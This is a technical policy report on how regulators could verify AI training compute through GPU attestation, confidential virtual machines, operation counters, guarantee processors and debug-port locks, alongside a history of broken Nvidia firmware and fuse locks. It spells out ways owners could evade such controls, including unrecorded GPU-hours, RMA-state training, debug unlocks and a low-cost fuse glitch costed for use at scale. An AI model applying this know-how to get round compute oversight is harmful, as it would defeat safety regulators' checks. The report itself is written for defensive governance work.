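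Frequent checks also produce false alarms. NVIDIA warns that its repair for faulty memory channels on some Hopper GPUs changes the measurements, which can make attestation fail with certain driver versions. The regulator would need repair records to tell a repaired GPU from an altered one. The regulator also learns nothing about the owner's programs or how the GPUs work together, however often the GPUs report their firmware.

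### Recording programs in a confidential virtual machine

A confidential virtual machine is a protected environment on the server's main processor. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and can sign a measurement of the software loaded at launch. Asad and Grunseid explain that a verifier can combine this measurement with the GPU's report. The measurement can cover the host portion of Nvidia's driver, which the GPU's report apparently leaves out.

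The boot report describes only the virtual machine's launch, so something inside the machine has to record what happens next. Petrie and Aarne describe work on this by two companies, EQTY Lab and Mithril Security. In EQTY Lab's approach, keys in the main processor and the GPU sign a record of the software loaded at the start, together with a temporary session key. The session key then signs any code or data that the owner loads for training. An auditor who receives the code, the data and the signed record can check that the code and data match the record.

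The regulator now has to trust the main processor and its maker, as well as the virtual machine's operating system, the driver and the recording software, which is a lot more code than the GPU's firmware. Gu and colleagues warn that a break-in to the virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection, and they cite a dozen papers on flaws in the AMD and Intel technologies that these machines use. Because a regulated owner may also be the tenant, the approved software would have to stop the tenant from running anything unrecorded, and the regulator would have to check that it does.

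A hash in the record identifies a program but doesn't show what the program does. If the owner wrote the program last week, somebody has to read or run it to find out whether it trains a model. This might take skilled engineers a long time, and the owner may not want to show them the code. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving regulators the logs after a delay, or keeping the logs at the data center unless an incident needs to be investigated. Either approach would protect recent secrets, but a violation could go unnoticed for longer.

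The owner can also run other software outside the virtual machine. Petrie and Aarne say the scheme makes records harder to falsify but can't prevent the owner from running such software. A regulator could look for missing time instead. The 10,000 GPUs have 7.2 million GPU-hours in 30 days. If the signed records account for 5 million, the remaining 2.2 million are enough for another 3.2×10^24 operations. The GPUs may have been idle or under repair, but the owner would have to show that with other evidence.

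The regulator would also have to work out which records belonged to the same training run before combining them. According to Nvidia's white paper, a confidential virtual machine on Blackwell can have at most eight GPUs, so the example needs at least 1,250 virtual machines, each of which would produce its own record.

### Counting operations, and whose privacy that costs

A counter that the owner can't alter would record how much a GPU computes without recording which programs it runs. Ansari considers the H100's performance counters the weakest of the proposed ways to measure computation when the owner is hostile. Nvidia designed them for debugging, and they are accessible through firmware interfaces. A counter for regulation would need a protected circuit, signed firmware to read it, and memory that keeps the total when the power goes off, all of which would become part of the trusted base.

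Confidential computing makes it harder to learn what a chip computes after boot, because Nvidia's full protected mode disables the performance counters to protect customers' privacy. Nvidia's development mode, CC-DevTools, keeps the encryption and makes the counters available, but if a regulator required this mode, the counters could again leak customers' private information.

Less detailed readings would probably satisfy both sides, because the risk comes mainly from watching counters closely during a run, and a regulator enforcing a threshold needs only occasional totals. In the example, each GPU performs about 3.5×10^19 operations a day. Its firmware could release one signed total a day, rounded to the nearest 10^18, while the detailed counters stayed closed. The rounding error would be at most 1.4%. Outsiders would learn very little about the model, but they could still see how busy the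 owner's GPUs were, which some companies would consider a trade secret. Nvidia would have to build this feature and make the count run in ordinary mode too.

The totals would be most useful for ruling out a violation. If all of an owner's GPUs have performed 6×10^24 operations in total since they left the factory, they can't have used more than 10^25 operations to train a model. The owner could still have started with a model partly trained elsewhere. If the total is 3×10^25, the counters don't show whether the GPUs trained one very large model, thirty small ones, or none because they were used for something else, such as weather simulation.

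Other measurements help somewhat with that distinction. Ansari describes classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, using signs such as power consumption, network traffic and memory use. At that rate, they would mislabel about 50 of every 1,000 jobs. The result comes from cooperative settings, and researchers haven't systematically tested the classifiers on owners who disguise their work. Power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation, but they are hard to falsify without physical changes, so they are a useful check on a counter.

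### Adding a guarantee processor

The most ambitious remedy is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and two coauthors propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler chip, the guarantee processor. This processor sits between the AI chip and everything outside, so it can inspect the data and instructions passing in either direction. It can then sign a narrow statement, such as "this model used fewer than 10^25 operations", without releasing the details.

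Petrie and Aarne's method for counting operations deals directly with work spread across many chips.

1. Each guarantee processor starts a log with its own chip's count at zero.
2. When the chip sends data to another chip, the guarantee processor attaches its whole log.
3. The receiving processor adds any chips that are new to its log. For chips already listed, it keeps the higher count.

Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, B's total would be 3,000, and A would add that to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, counting its own operations twice. With a separate entry for each chip, A's log lists 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, giving the correct total of 3,000. For a cluster of a million chips, the log would take up only about 30 megabytes.

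The count stays with the data, so a finished model can leave the cluster with a signed record of all the computation that could have contributed to it. An owner might try to reset the count by exporting a half-trained model and re-importing it as ordinary training data. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne would require an auditor to vouch for outside data, or make the owner wait before using it. With a three-month wait, ten runs at the limit would need nine waits, or 27 months. The system would allow small amounts of unexplained data but keep a tally of them.

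The guarantee processor could also check what the programs do. The developer would declare each operation, such as a matrix multiplication, and the processor would repeat a random sample and compare the results. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving the processor about 1/192 of a Blackwell GPU's computing power, enough to repeat roughly 0.5% of the work. If an owner falsified 1,000 operations and each had a 0.5% chance of being in the sample, the processor would miss all of them less than 1% of the time. This assumes that the processor sees the GPU's real memory. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that a sophisticated owner might be able to falsify memory readings that pass through several other components before reaching the processor.

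FlexHEG adds more to the trusted base than the other remedies. The regulator has to trust the new processor, its firmware, the enclosure, the factories that make them and whoever can approve updates. Under the proposal, the design would be public, so that auditors could check randomly chosen chips against it, and each update could require approval from several parties. The enclosure is a harder problem, because it has to let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat per chip, and technicians can't easily repair what is sealed inside. Petrie and Aarne think that a nation-state could probably break even the best enclosures available in 2025.

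Even if nobody breached the enclosure, some activity would stay hidden from the regulator. Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising place for outside developers to put a guarantee processor, but NVLink traffic between GPUs in the same server doesn't pass through the network card, so the regulator would have to treat each server as one large chip. The regulator may also need a classifier to decide whether a declared series of operations amounts to a forbidden kind of training, and an owner willing to risk detection could keep adjusting a forbidden job until it passed. The system would not cover GPUs without a guarantee processor.

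Many such GPUs could remain in use for years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in flexHEG hardware would need 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development, counting from when a manufacturer starts work. Retrofitted parts could arrive in two to four years if they are easy to integrate. In April 2026, Ansari still classed flexHEG as needing research and development. Its proposers expect early versions to be less secure and to support only simpler rules. Counting operations would therefore be a sensible first rule, since it doesn't require the processor to judge what a program is for.

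## Closing debug ports, test modes and service unlocks

Engineers need a way to reach a GPU's circuits without relying on firmware, because a GPU that fails to start can't run software to diagnose the fault. Factories also need this access to find defects. Their test equipment links the chip's internal storage cells into long chains, sets them to known values and reads them back. The usual connection is JTAG, a standard test interface that uses a handful of pins. An outside computer can often use it to stop a processor and read or change its memory.

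Access through debug ports, test modes or service unlocks can override secure boot. After a GPU has started approved firmware, someone with an open debug port can pause the processor and change the license check in memory. The attestation report will still show the hash from start-up. Nvidia's lock on loaded firmware might not help, depending on whether it also applies to the debug port.

### The life of an OpenTitan chip

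OpenTitan, an open-source chip design, has a detailed public scheme for opening and closing debug and test access. According to OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle*, each chip records its state in write-once memory, and the hardware allows different functions in each state. The RMA state is named after "return material authorization", the industry's term for a return to the maker.

| State | Purpose | Test circuits | Debug port | Runs software | Device secret |
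| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAW, TEST_LOCKED | New or in transit | Closed | Closed | No | Not yet allowed |
| TEST_UNLOCKED | Factory testing | Open | Open | Yes | Not yet allowed |
| DEV | Software development | Closed | Open | Yes | Allowed |
| PROD | Normal use | Closed | Closed | Yes | Allowed |
| PROD_END | Normal use, no RMA possible | Closed | Closed | Yes | Allowed |
| RMA | Analysis of returned chips | Open | Open | Yes | Produces different keys |
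| SCRAP | End of life | Closed | Closed | No | Unusable |

All new chips share one password for leaving the RAW state. This does little harm, because the hardware doesn't accept a device secret until factory testing is over.

A transition is irreversible because, like an anti-rollback counter, it sets bits that nothing can reset. Any pattern of bits that doesn't match a recognized state disables the chip, so an attacker who sets a few extra bits should disable the chip rather than unlock it. OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* adds that the chip must restart after every attempted transition, even a failed one, which would slow down anyone trying to guess a password.

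To move a production chip to RMA, the maker must supply a password unique to that chip. The hardware erases the customer's code and data before the move, and the chip can never return to PROD. The chip also uses its state to calculate its keys, much as DICE uses firmware hashes, so it has different keys in RMA than it had in PROD. Nobody can use its open ports to impersonate the production chip or decrypt the former customer's data.

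These measures protect the chip's old identity, but a regulator also has to consider that a chip in RMA can still run software. OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)* assigns such a chip the test keys for checking firmware instead of the production keys. A GPU built the same way might be able to train models in RMA with no license check. An owner trying to escape control could want that, and would care little about losing the old identity. The RMA state in a GPU should therefore disable something that large training runs need, such as the fast links to other GPUs.

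Chips in DEV raise a similar concern because they can have a device secret and an open debug port at the same time. A vendor shouldn't give them production certificates, and a regulator shouldn't register them.

### What each kind of lock costs

The table compares four ways to control access on 100,000 chips of one design.

| Lock | If someone copies what a technician used | Cost for repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
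| Permanently closed port | There is nothing to copy | Engineers can't examine a fault inside the chip |
| One password for all chips | All 100,000 chips are open | Very low, and it works offline |
| A different password for each chip | One chip is open | The vendor must store and protect 100,000 passwords |
| Signature for one chip and one session | No other chip or session is open | The chip must be able to check a signature, and the technician must reach the signer |

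OpenTitan permanently closes the debug port in PROD_END and rules out temporary unlocks in PROD. Its designers explain that a safe temporary unlock would need a time limit, a limit on restarts and protection against replay, and that an outsider could still take over the chip without the processor detecting it. An engineer who needs to inspect the chip has to use RMA, which ends its working life. If 100 GPUs a year needed this and each cost $30,000, replacements would cost $3 million a year.

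Caliptra, which reuses OpenTitan's life-cycle controller, does allow temporary unlocks in production. CHIPS Alliance describes the procedure.

1. The technician sets a physical pin before the chip starts, so software alone can't begin an unlock.
2. The chip erases its device secret before it opens any port.
3. The technician asks for one of up to eight levels of access.
4. The chip replies with its identifier and a random challenge.
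5. The signer signs the challenge with two keys. One uses conventional cryptography and the other a method designed to resist quantum computers.
6. The chip compares the public keys with a hash in its fuses for that level, checks the signatures and opens the ports assigned to that level.

Caliptra's specification calls the erasure in step 2 irreversible, but the CHIPS Alliance provisioning guide describes erasing the fuses only when a chip enters the scrap state. The unlock probably clears only the copy in use, and the chip would then read the secret from its fuses again at the next normal start. That would suit a repair center, because the GPU would get its identity back. An auditor should confirm this, since the register has to treat a GPU that recovers its identity differently from one that has lost it.

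The same state name can also mean different things on different chips. Caliptra has a PROD_END state too, and a chip in it can't enter RMA, but the signed unlock still works. A rule requiring every GPU to be in PROD_END would close the debug port on an OpenTitan-style chip but leave a way to open it on a Caliptra one.

The signing key is the weak point of this method, because anyone who steals it can unlock every chip that accepts it. Caliptra's reference fuse map includes fuses for revoking stolen firmware-signing keys but none for revoking debug keys, so a GPU maker might have to add them. It could also use different debug keys for different batches, so that a stolen key unlocks fewer chips.

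Arm's *Authenticated Debug Access Control* (2022), a standard for the same kind of unlock, lets a certificate restrict access to one chip, one life-cycle state and certain functions. The chip grants a permission only if three conditions hold:

granted = requested AND allowed by the certificates AND allowed by the chip

If the maker permanently blocks changes to the license counter at the factory, even a certificate that grants every permission can't allow them. The maker can also lock a permission on, so an auditor has to check which permissions are locked on as well as which are locked off.

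Under Arm's standard, switching the power off should lock the chip again, but an ordinary reset may leave it unlocked. A GPU that stays powered for three months could therefore stay unlocked the whole time, so a regulator would also want a time limit on each unlock.

### Nvidia's debug access outside confidential-computing mode

Nertney and Mandakolathur write that Nvidia disables JTAG "when the GPU is operating in Confidential Mode". In this mode, the server's remote-management processor can read only basic information about the card's health. The separate developer mode leaves the performance counters open, as described earlier.

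The white paper doesn't cover what happens to JTAG when confidential-computing mode is off. The port might be open to anyone, or it might always require Nvidia's authorization, with confidential-computing mode blocking even authorized access. Both would fit the published statement, but the difference matters to a regulator because a license check has to work in ordinary operation, where an owner with JTAG access might be able to change it. The owner might also be able to alter fuses or flash memory with the mode off, and some of those changes could last after it was switched on again. A laboratory could learn a good deal by connecting a debugger to an H100 with the mode on and off, but Nvidia would have to say whether a port that didn't respond would still open for someone with the right signature.

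Nvidia uses signed unlocks elsewhere in its data-center equipment. Its *mlxtokengenerator* tool creates service requests for switches and network adapters, which a dedicated server signs before the operator installs them. Some types of request include a challenge from the device. The tool can also prepare requests for every suitable device it finds, which is convenient for maintenance but would make it easy for an approver to sign hundreds without looking at each one.

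NVIDIA also has debug tokens for compute trays that combine its Grace processors with GPUs. Its *Operational Security Requirements* tells operators to remove a token after use and reset the storage of the tray's main processors and management controllers. An ordinary operator has good reason to do this, but a regulated owner could leave the token in place. For its switch trays, NVIDIA (2025) lists a function that shows whether a token is installed. A regulator would want the same information about GPUs, in a form the owner can't edit. NVIDIA's public instructions don't make clear what, if anything, a compute-tray token unlocks on the GPU itself.

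NVIDIA documents that its attestation service's results already include a field for whether the GPU's debug facilities are enabled, but it doesn't explain how the verifier fills in that field. The GPU might sign a specific debug setting, or the verifier might infer that debugging is off because the other measurements match. A signed setting would be much stronger evidence.

*EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), a draft by engineers at Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia, proposes a newer format that combines reports on a protected virtual machine and its GPUs. It is less helpful for checking a GPU's debug state, because it has separate debug fields for the virtual machine and its operating system but none for the GPU. In its sample result, the GPU passes even though the verifier found no reference values for the fuses.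 The draft also mentions that a GPU can answer through a separate management channel for infrastructure checks, which suggests that a regulator may eventually be able to get a report without going through the owner's virtual machine.

### What a regulator should require

1. The GPU's signed report should include its life-cycle state and whether any debug port has been open since power-on. A report that covers only the present moment would miss a port that someone opened, used and closed.
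2. Before any port opens, the GPU should make its identity key unusable. It should also refuse large workloads until it has locked again, because an unlocked GPU without an identity can still compute.
3. The GPU should set a fuse at each unlock and report the total. The vendor's log would miss an unlock made with a stolen key, but the fuse count would include it. Eight or sixteen fuses might be enough, since most GPUs should never need an unlock.
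4. The vendor and the regulator should both have to approve. Caliptra's procedure already uses two signatures, so the vendor could hold one key and the regulator the other. The drawback is that if somebody broke one of the two signature methods, the holder of the other key could unlock chips alone.
5. The regulator's register should follow every GPU that leaves for repair until it returns or until someone witnesses its destruction.

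### A faulty GPU sent abroad

If a registered GPU keeps failing during training runs and the nearest repair center is in another country, the owner should first collect the diagnostic data available without an unlock. NVIDIA lists self-test results and root-of-trust logs that operators can get from Hopper and Blackwell boards through the management controller. If these identify the fault, nobody has to open a debug port.

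If they don't, the regulator records the GPU's fuse measurements and unlock count before it leaves. The repair center connects the GPU and forwards its challenge to the vendor and regulator, who each sign it. The center never holds a signing key, so a corrupt employee or a local government can't take one from it. Arm gives a similar example of a technician who gets an unlock token from the cloud.

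However, the center has an unlocked GPU on its bench. Arm's standard treats the computer at the other end of the cable as trustworthy and leaves the security of the connection to others. Staff could also use an approved session for something neither approver intended. Narrow permissions reduce this risk, and secure boot will check the firmware again once the GPU has locked. The regulator can also compare the fuse measurements with those it recorded earlier, allowing for changes the repair was supposed to make. None of these checks would reveal an extra component on the circuit board, so an inspector should look at the board when the GPU returns.

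A GPU whose security processor has failed can't issue a challenge or check a signature, so the signed unlock doesn't work. It also can't prove its identity, so an owner could put a copied label on a broken GPU from the scrap market, send that one abroad and keep the real one. The regulator should revoke the reported GPU's identity at once, but the real GPU might still be able to run offline without a license. If it can, the repair center would have to confirm the identity another way, for example by reading a serial number from the chip's fuses in a laboratory.

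If the center replaces the GPU, the old identity has to be retired from the register and the new one added. The old GPU may go into the RMA state for analysis, and it should then go into the SCRAP state and be physically destroyed. In Caliptra, both transitions require someone to set a physical pin, so an intruder on the network can't scrap a data center's working chips. But the regulator also depends on somebody at the repair center to complete the last step, so it should ask for a witness or a video.

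Returns for repair also give an owner an excuse for missing GPUs. Suppose 5% of an owner's 10,000 GPUs go for repair each year and each is away for 60 days. About 82 will be away at any time (500 × 60/365). If the owner's records list 300 as away for repair, the regulator should count the GPUs at the repair center. To do this at a center abroad, the regulator needs the other government's permission or an auditor whom both governments accept, and should arrange this before approving the center.

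## How Nvidia's firmware locks have held up

Much of the public evidence about the strength of Nvidia's firmware locks comes from people who wanted more performance from cards they already owned. Like a regulated owner, they have physical access, no deadline and a reason to want the lock to fail. But most of them have little money and publicize their successes, unlike a company evading a regulator.

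### Signature checks since 2014

Nvidia's GPUs contain several small control processors called Falcons. SEC2, which protects the H100's identity key, comes from this family. In 2014, with the GeForce 900 series of its Maxwell generation, Nvidia began using a Falcon to check the firmware in a card's flash memory, and the cards stopped accepting altered versions. Until then, owners had often edited this firmware to raise a card's power limit or clock speed. The change also prevented Nouveau, an open-source driver written by volunteers, from running the new cards at full speed, because only signed firmware could raise the clock speed.

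In August 2023, hobbyists released two free tools that bypassed the signature check on cards from the Maxwell generation through Turing, which Nvidia introduced in 2018. The tools needed only an ordinary PC. The check had lasted almost nine years on the oldest of these cards and about five on the newest. Nvidia doesn't appear to have announced a fix for cards it had already sold.

The tools were more limited on the next two generations of gaming cards, Ampere and Ada. They could install firmware from a different card, but only if it had a genuine Nvidia signature. A gamer might use this to raise a card's power limit. It would be a bigger problem for a regulator if Nvidia put a license check in one model's firmware but not in another's, because an owner could avoid the check by installing the second model's firmware unmodified. The signed part of each firmware file should therefore list the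 models it is for, and GPUs of any other model should reject it.

### The certificates stolen in 2022

In February 2022, a group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network. It later published two of the company's code-signing certificates along with their private keys, and criminals used them to make malware look like Nvidia software. Both certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with them.

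These certificates were for Windows software. GPUs check their firmware against different keys, and there is no public evidence that the thieves got those. The group claimed to have firmware and documents about Falcon, so it might have taken a key that it never published. But if a firmware-signing key had become public, the 2023 tools would have been largely unnecessary, since anyone could have signed altered firmware for the cards that trusted it. The thieves could still have sold a key privately, so a regulator should ask Nvidia where it kept its firmware keys during the break-in.

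In November 2021, Nvidia disclosed a flaw in a control processor inside its GPUs and Tegra chips that could let someone with high-level access to the computer generate valid firmware for that processor without stealing it.

The thieves demanded, among other things, that Nvidia remove the limits it had put on cryptocurrency mining with its gaming cards. Nvidia had introduced those limits in 2021 alongside a separate line of cards for miners. The top model in that line, the CMP 170HX, is now the best-documented case of Nvidia's locks failing.

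### A mining card built on the A100's die

The CMP 170HX uses the GA100, the Ampere chip in Nvidia's A100 data-center GPU. It went on sale on September 1, 2021, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA CMP 170HX 8 GB*. Nvidia sold it with 8 or 10 GB of usable memory and much less computing power than the A100. Ernicke explains in *Nvidia-Mining-GPU* that the 8 GB version physically contains 80 GB of memory.

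In the summer of 2026, a free software tool restored much of the disabled memory and some of the computing speed. *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM* (Liu, 2026) reported that 8 GB cards went up to 64 GB and 10 GB cards to 40 GB. The lock had held for almost five years. The software change is reversible and requires no physical modification of the card.

On November 10, an engineer who publishes as Kate went further by inducing a hardware fault that allowed permanent changes to the chip's fuse settings. Nine of the ten cards Kate examined then had the full 80 GB, and the tenth had 64 GB. The equipment cost about $8 to $10 (Leong, 2026, *An $8 Hack Unleashes 80GB On NVIDIA's 8GB Mining GPU*). Each card needed soldering and one to 48 hours of repeated attempts, and a mistake could ruin the card.

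The table compares an 8 GB card at each stage with a retail A100. The speeds, in trillions of operations per second, come from one test of half-precision arithmetic.

| | As sold | After the software change | After the fuse change | Retail A100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usable memory | 8 GB | 64 GB | 80 GB on nine of ten cards | Up to 80 GB |
| Active compute units | 70 | 70 | 120 to 126 | 108 |
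| Speed in the test | Not reported | 50.1 | 85.9 | 72.5 |

The fuse change raised the speed by 71%, as expected from an increase from 70 compute units to 120. The claim that the card beats an A100 is less certain. Amir (2026) pointed out in *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* that this claim is based on a single benchmark. The benchmark also leaves out the tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the arithmetic in AI training.

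Others have repeated the result. *NVIDIA CMP 170HX* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a hobbyist who reached 80 GB and 126 compute units after nearly 15 hours of work, with help from AI coding tools. Other owners also succeeded, though some failed while changing the fuses. Ten cards are too few to estimate the odds reliably. Even if they had been a random sample, a 90% success rate would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 56% to almost 100%.

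It also isn't clear why Nvidia disabled so much. Chipmakers turn off defective parts to sell an imperfect chip as a cheaper model, but they also turn off working parts to keep their product lines distinct. Ernicke says Kate's tests can't show how much of the disabled capacity was defective and how much worked. Some of it probably was defective. On the 10 GB cards, an experimental setting made 80 GB visible, but programs hung or reported errors when they used more than about 40 GB.

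HardverFokusz.hu's *80 GB VRAM-ra hackelték az Nvidia bányászkártyáját* (2026) reports that Kate told Nvidia about the weakness before publishing. Nvidia doesn't appear to have replied publicly.

### What the unlocked cards were worth

The card's price closely followed its usefulness. HEXUS found it listed at $4,435 in October 2021. After Ethereum stopped using the kind of mining the card was built for, OSnews reported that cards from closed mining farms were selling in China for $400 to $500. By 2026, used cards cost even less, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA CMP 170HX Prices Surge Past $1,000*.

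| Time | Price of a CMP 170HX |
| --- | --- |
| October 2021 | $4,435 |
| After mining ended | $400 to $500 |
| 2026, before the software tool | $100 to $200 |
| 2026, after the software tool | $1,200 to $2,000 in some listings |
| November 2026 | $2,500 |

MPAK (2026), in *Старенькие майнинговые карты Nvidia CMP 170HX взлетели в цене на порядок*, had reported a roughly tenfold rise by August 8. These are mostly asking prices, and Liu's headline still listed the card at $250 ten days later. Tom's Hardware reported the November price and a price of $20,000 for an A100. A modified card wouldn't sell for that much, because it has no warranty and may lack the A100's fast connections. Even so, a buyer who got a quarter of an A100's value from it, or $5,000, would gain $2,500.

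Demand for A100s drew smugglers as well as hobbyists. James (2026) reported in June, in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, that five-year-old A100 servers had tripled in price in China, to as much as $82,000.

### How much this says about an H100

The mining card's fuses controlled which of its parts the chip used. A device identity key is a secret that an owner would have to read to impersonate a GPU. Changing a setting like the mining card's doesn't reveal that key, even if both are stored in fuses. Nobody has publicly reported extracting an H100's identity key.

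Leong writes that the November fault temporarily bypassed secure boot as well as the fuse locks. A secure boot bypass would matter much more to a regulator, because it could let an owner remove a license check. Ernicke's more detailed account describes only the fuse controller, the circuit that manages the fuses. Neither account describes anyone running altered firmware, and a laboratory would have to test whether the same fault could make the chip accept it.

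The GA100 also predates Hopper and Blackwell, which have different security hardware. Nvidia may have changed the fuse controller too, but it hasn't published enough for outsiders to tell. The A100 is the mining card's closest relative, so a regulator should assume that the A100's fuse settings are equally vulnerable until Nvidia shows otherwise. The break is also a reason to commission a test of the H100.

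No one has publicly broken the equivalent locks on Hopper or Blackwell, but this is weak evidence that the locks are strong. H100s reached customers in late 2022, about four years ago, and nobody had publicly broken the CMP 170HX's locks four years after it went on sale either. Hobbyists could also buy the mining card for $100 and afford to ruin a few, but hardly any could do that with a $30,000 GPU. The organizations that can afford to experiment on H100s have less reason to publish what they find.

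### When the clock starts

The five years that the mining card's locks lasted overstate how long they could resist a determined owner, because the cards were nearly worthless for much of that time and few people had a reason to attack them. Interest then rose suddenly, which Liu attributes to a memory shortage and high prices for graphics cards. People defeated the fuse settings within about three months of the first reports of the software tool.

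The H100 may have gone four years without a public break partly because its owners had nothing to gain from one, as was the case with smartcards before pay-TV. The relevant time to failure therefore starts when breaking the lock becomes valuable. For a license requirement, that is the day the regulator announces it.

### A physical attack that costs hundreds of dollars

Ansari's view that physical attacks don't scale to thousands of chips may hold for attacks that open the chip's package. The fuse change needed only soldering, so its cost per card is far lower. Suppose each card takes two hours of a technician's time at $50 an hour and 5% of attempts ruin a $2,500 card. Even with new equipment every time, the average cost is

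$10 + 2 × $50 + 0.05 × $2,500 = $235 per card

If the attempts can run unattended and take 15 hours per card, 100 setups running around the clock could process 160 cards a day, or 10,000 in about nine weeks. An owner could easily do this in an ordinary warehouse. With $30,000 GPUs, the same failure rate would raise the average cost per card to about $1,600, which is still small next to the value of an unlicensed GPU.

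So a class break can be dangerous even if the owner has to physically access each chip. A regulator should ask for separate estimates of what any known attack costs to discover and what it costs to repeat. The $8 figure that reporters emphasized leaves out Kate's time and the ruined cards.

The simplest way to protect a feature limit is to leave the extra capacity out of the hardware. The software tool could restore 64 GB because the memory was already in the package. This matters for export rules because vendors sometimes sell reduced versions of their chips to stay below a legal limit. Nvidia's A800, for example, is an A100 with slower links between GPUs. A regulator should judge such a product by what the silicon could do if unlocked, unless the vendor shows that the missing capacity is physically absent or destroyed.

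### Repairing a lock after it fails

Nvidia can release new drivers, but people who want the extra memory can keep using an old one. Popular AI reports that the software tool's original developer stopped working on it in late November and that other people now maintain copies. A regulator can't rely on getting a method withdrawn once it is public.

The weakness in the fuse controller is harder to repair because the controller is part of the silicon. New firmware might compare a chip's settings with a signed record of its factory settings and stop the chip from starting if they differ. This would work only if the owner installed the firmware and the chip rejected older versions.

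Fuse bits stayed set once written, but the chip accepted additional fuse records that turned disabled parts back on. Designers can avoid this by ensuring that setting more bits can only add restrictions, as in an anti-rollback counter. A feature lock could work this way if each compute unit had its own disabling fuse and no later record could override it. The chip also has to read the fuses correctly at every start, so designers would need circuits that detect faults and halt the chip.

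### Whether attestation would notice

An attestation report that covered only GPU firmware might miss both changes to the mining card. The software tool changes Nvidia's Linux driver, which runs on the owner's computer. The H100's attestation records apparently leave out that part of the driver. The fuse change needn't alter any firmware file, so the hashes could all match.

A report would have to include the fuse settings to catch the fuse change. According to HardverFokusz.hu, the GA100 has 16,384 fuses, which hold only two kilobytes of data. The factory could record one hash of all the fuses that hold settings, excluding those that hold secrets, and the GPU could report a hash of the same fuses each time it starts. Each chip would need its own reference hash, because chips have different defects. Authorized repairs also change some fuses, so the vendor would have to update the chip's reference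 hash after each repair.

A regulator should fail any GPU whose fuse hash has no reference value. The hash should also come from a circuit that an owner can't disturb in the same way as the fuse controller, or the reported hash could repeat the controller's error.

An inspector could measure the card's available memory and number of compute units to check for the fuse change without relying on a report. This wouldn't reliably catch the software change, because a card that had been using 64 GB that morning would show 8 GB again with the inspector's own unmodified driver.

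## Custom accelerators whose maker also runs the data center

Google, Amazon and Microsoft design their TPU, Trainium and Maia accelerators mainly for their own data centers and rent out computing time on them, so few of the chips reach a resale market. This makes it hard for hobbyists to test the chips' security as they could test the restrictions on Nvidia's mining card, which anyone could buy. The absence of publicly known breaches is therefore even weaker evidence of security than it is for the H100, and a regulator has to start from what each company has published about itself.

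### Google's Titan chip and the TPU

Titan, Google's small security chip, sits on the circuit board between a processor and the flash memory that holds the processor's firmware. According to Google Cloud, that processor can be a server's main processor, its management controller or a machine-learning accelerator. The two chips start in a set order at power-on.

1. Titan holds the processor in reset while Titan's own boot ROM runs and checks the signature on Titan's firmware.
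2. Titan's firmware checks the signature on the processor's firmware. Until that check succeeds, Titan blocks access to the flash memory.
3. Titan releases the processor, which can then send Titan measurements of any further software it loads.

Google signs both sets of firmware. It keeps the signing key for Titan's own firmware on an offline machine, and several people have to agree before anyone can use the key.

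Google's other systems then look up Titan's public key in the company's registry. According to Google Cloud, a machine can use its credential for Google's network only if its boot measurements satisfy Google's policy. If an employee altered a server's firmware, the server could probably no longer work with the others. But Google writes the policy, keeps the registry and does the checking, so outsiders don't see the evidence.

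Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* lists the attackers that the hardware should withstand: dishonest insiders with physical access or privileged accounts, and outsiders who break in over the network. The list doesn't include Google's own management deciding to mislead a regulator. Google offers confidential computing, but like Nvidia's mode, it doesn't help a regulator when Google trains its own models.

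*Silicon-Level Sovereignty* (Rajwade, 2026), an article by a Google engineer, describes Titan as the root of trust for the entire server that holds a TPU v5p. The documented root is therefore on the board, and it's unclear whether the TPU has its own identity key. If it doesn't, Titan's signature identifies only the board, and Google could replace the TPUs on it without changing the signature. Google Cloud also acknowledges that attackers can get around an external root of trust by tampering with the slow connection between it and the chip it protects.

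### Amazon's Nitro system and Trainium

Amazon puts its root of trust on a separate card in the server, called the Nitro Controller in AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*. The card has its own processor and boot ROM, and it stores the server's firmware on an encrypted drive. If the card's start-up software has changed, the data needed to finish starting up stays locked and Amazon takes the server out of service. The Nitro Security Chip holds the server's main processors in reset until the controller has checked their firmware, and later prevents them from rewriting it. Amazon signs the cards' firmware and the hypervisor, the program that divides a server among customers.

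AWS says Nitro protects all the Nitro-based servers it rents out with Trainium chips. The same Amazon team designs Nitro and Trainium. But Amazon's description of Nitro doesn't include a root of trust on the Trainium chip, so the documented protection covers only the server around the chip. Rama (2024) reported that Amazon planned to extend Nitro's encryption to Trainium2, but encrypting data on its way to a chip wouldn't by itself show which firmware the chip runs.

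In September 2025, Amazon began letting customers verify the software on their rented servers, including those with AI chips (AWS, 2025). The customer builds a disk image, records its hash and compares it with a signed report from the server. Amazon's key service can also withhold decryption keys from any server whose report doesn't match.

The NitroTPM attestation document covers the customer's software better than Amazon's. Two of its registers would normally hold measurements of the first boot code, which Amazon controls. AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* explains that these registers instead hold constant values so that Amazon can update the code safely, which means the two values stay the same when the code changes.

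Amazon's hypervisor signs the attestation document. AWS's *Validate a NitroTPM Attestation Document* shows that the certificate chain ends in Amazon's own root certificate, which is valid for 30 years. It also tells customers to turn off revocation-list checks, so they couldn't learn from a revocation list that someone had stolen a signing key.

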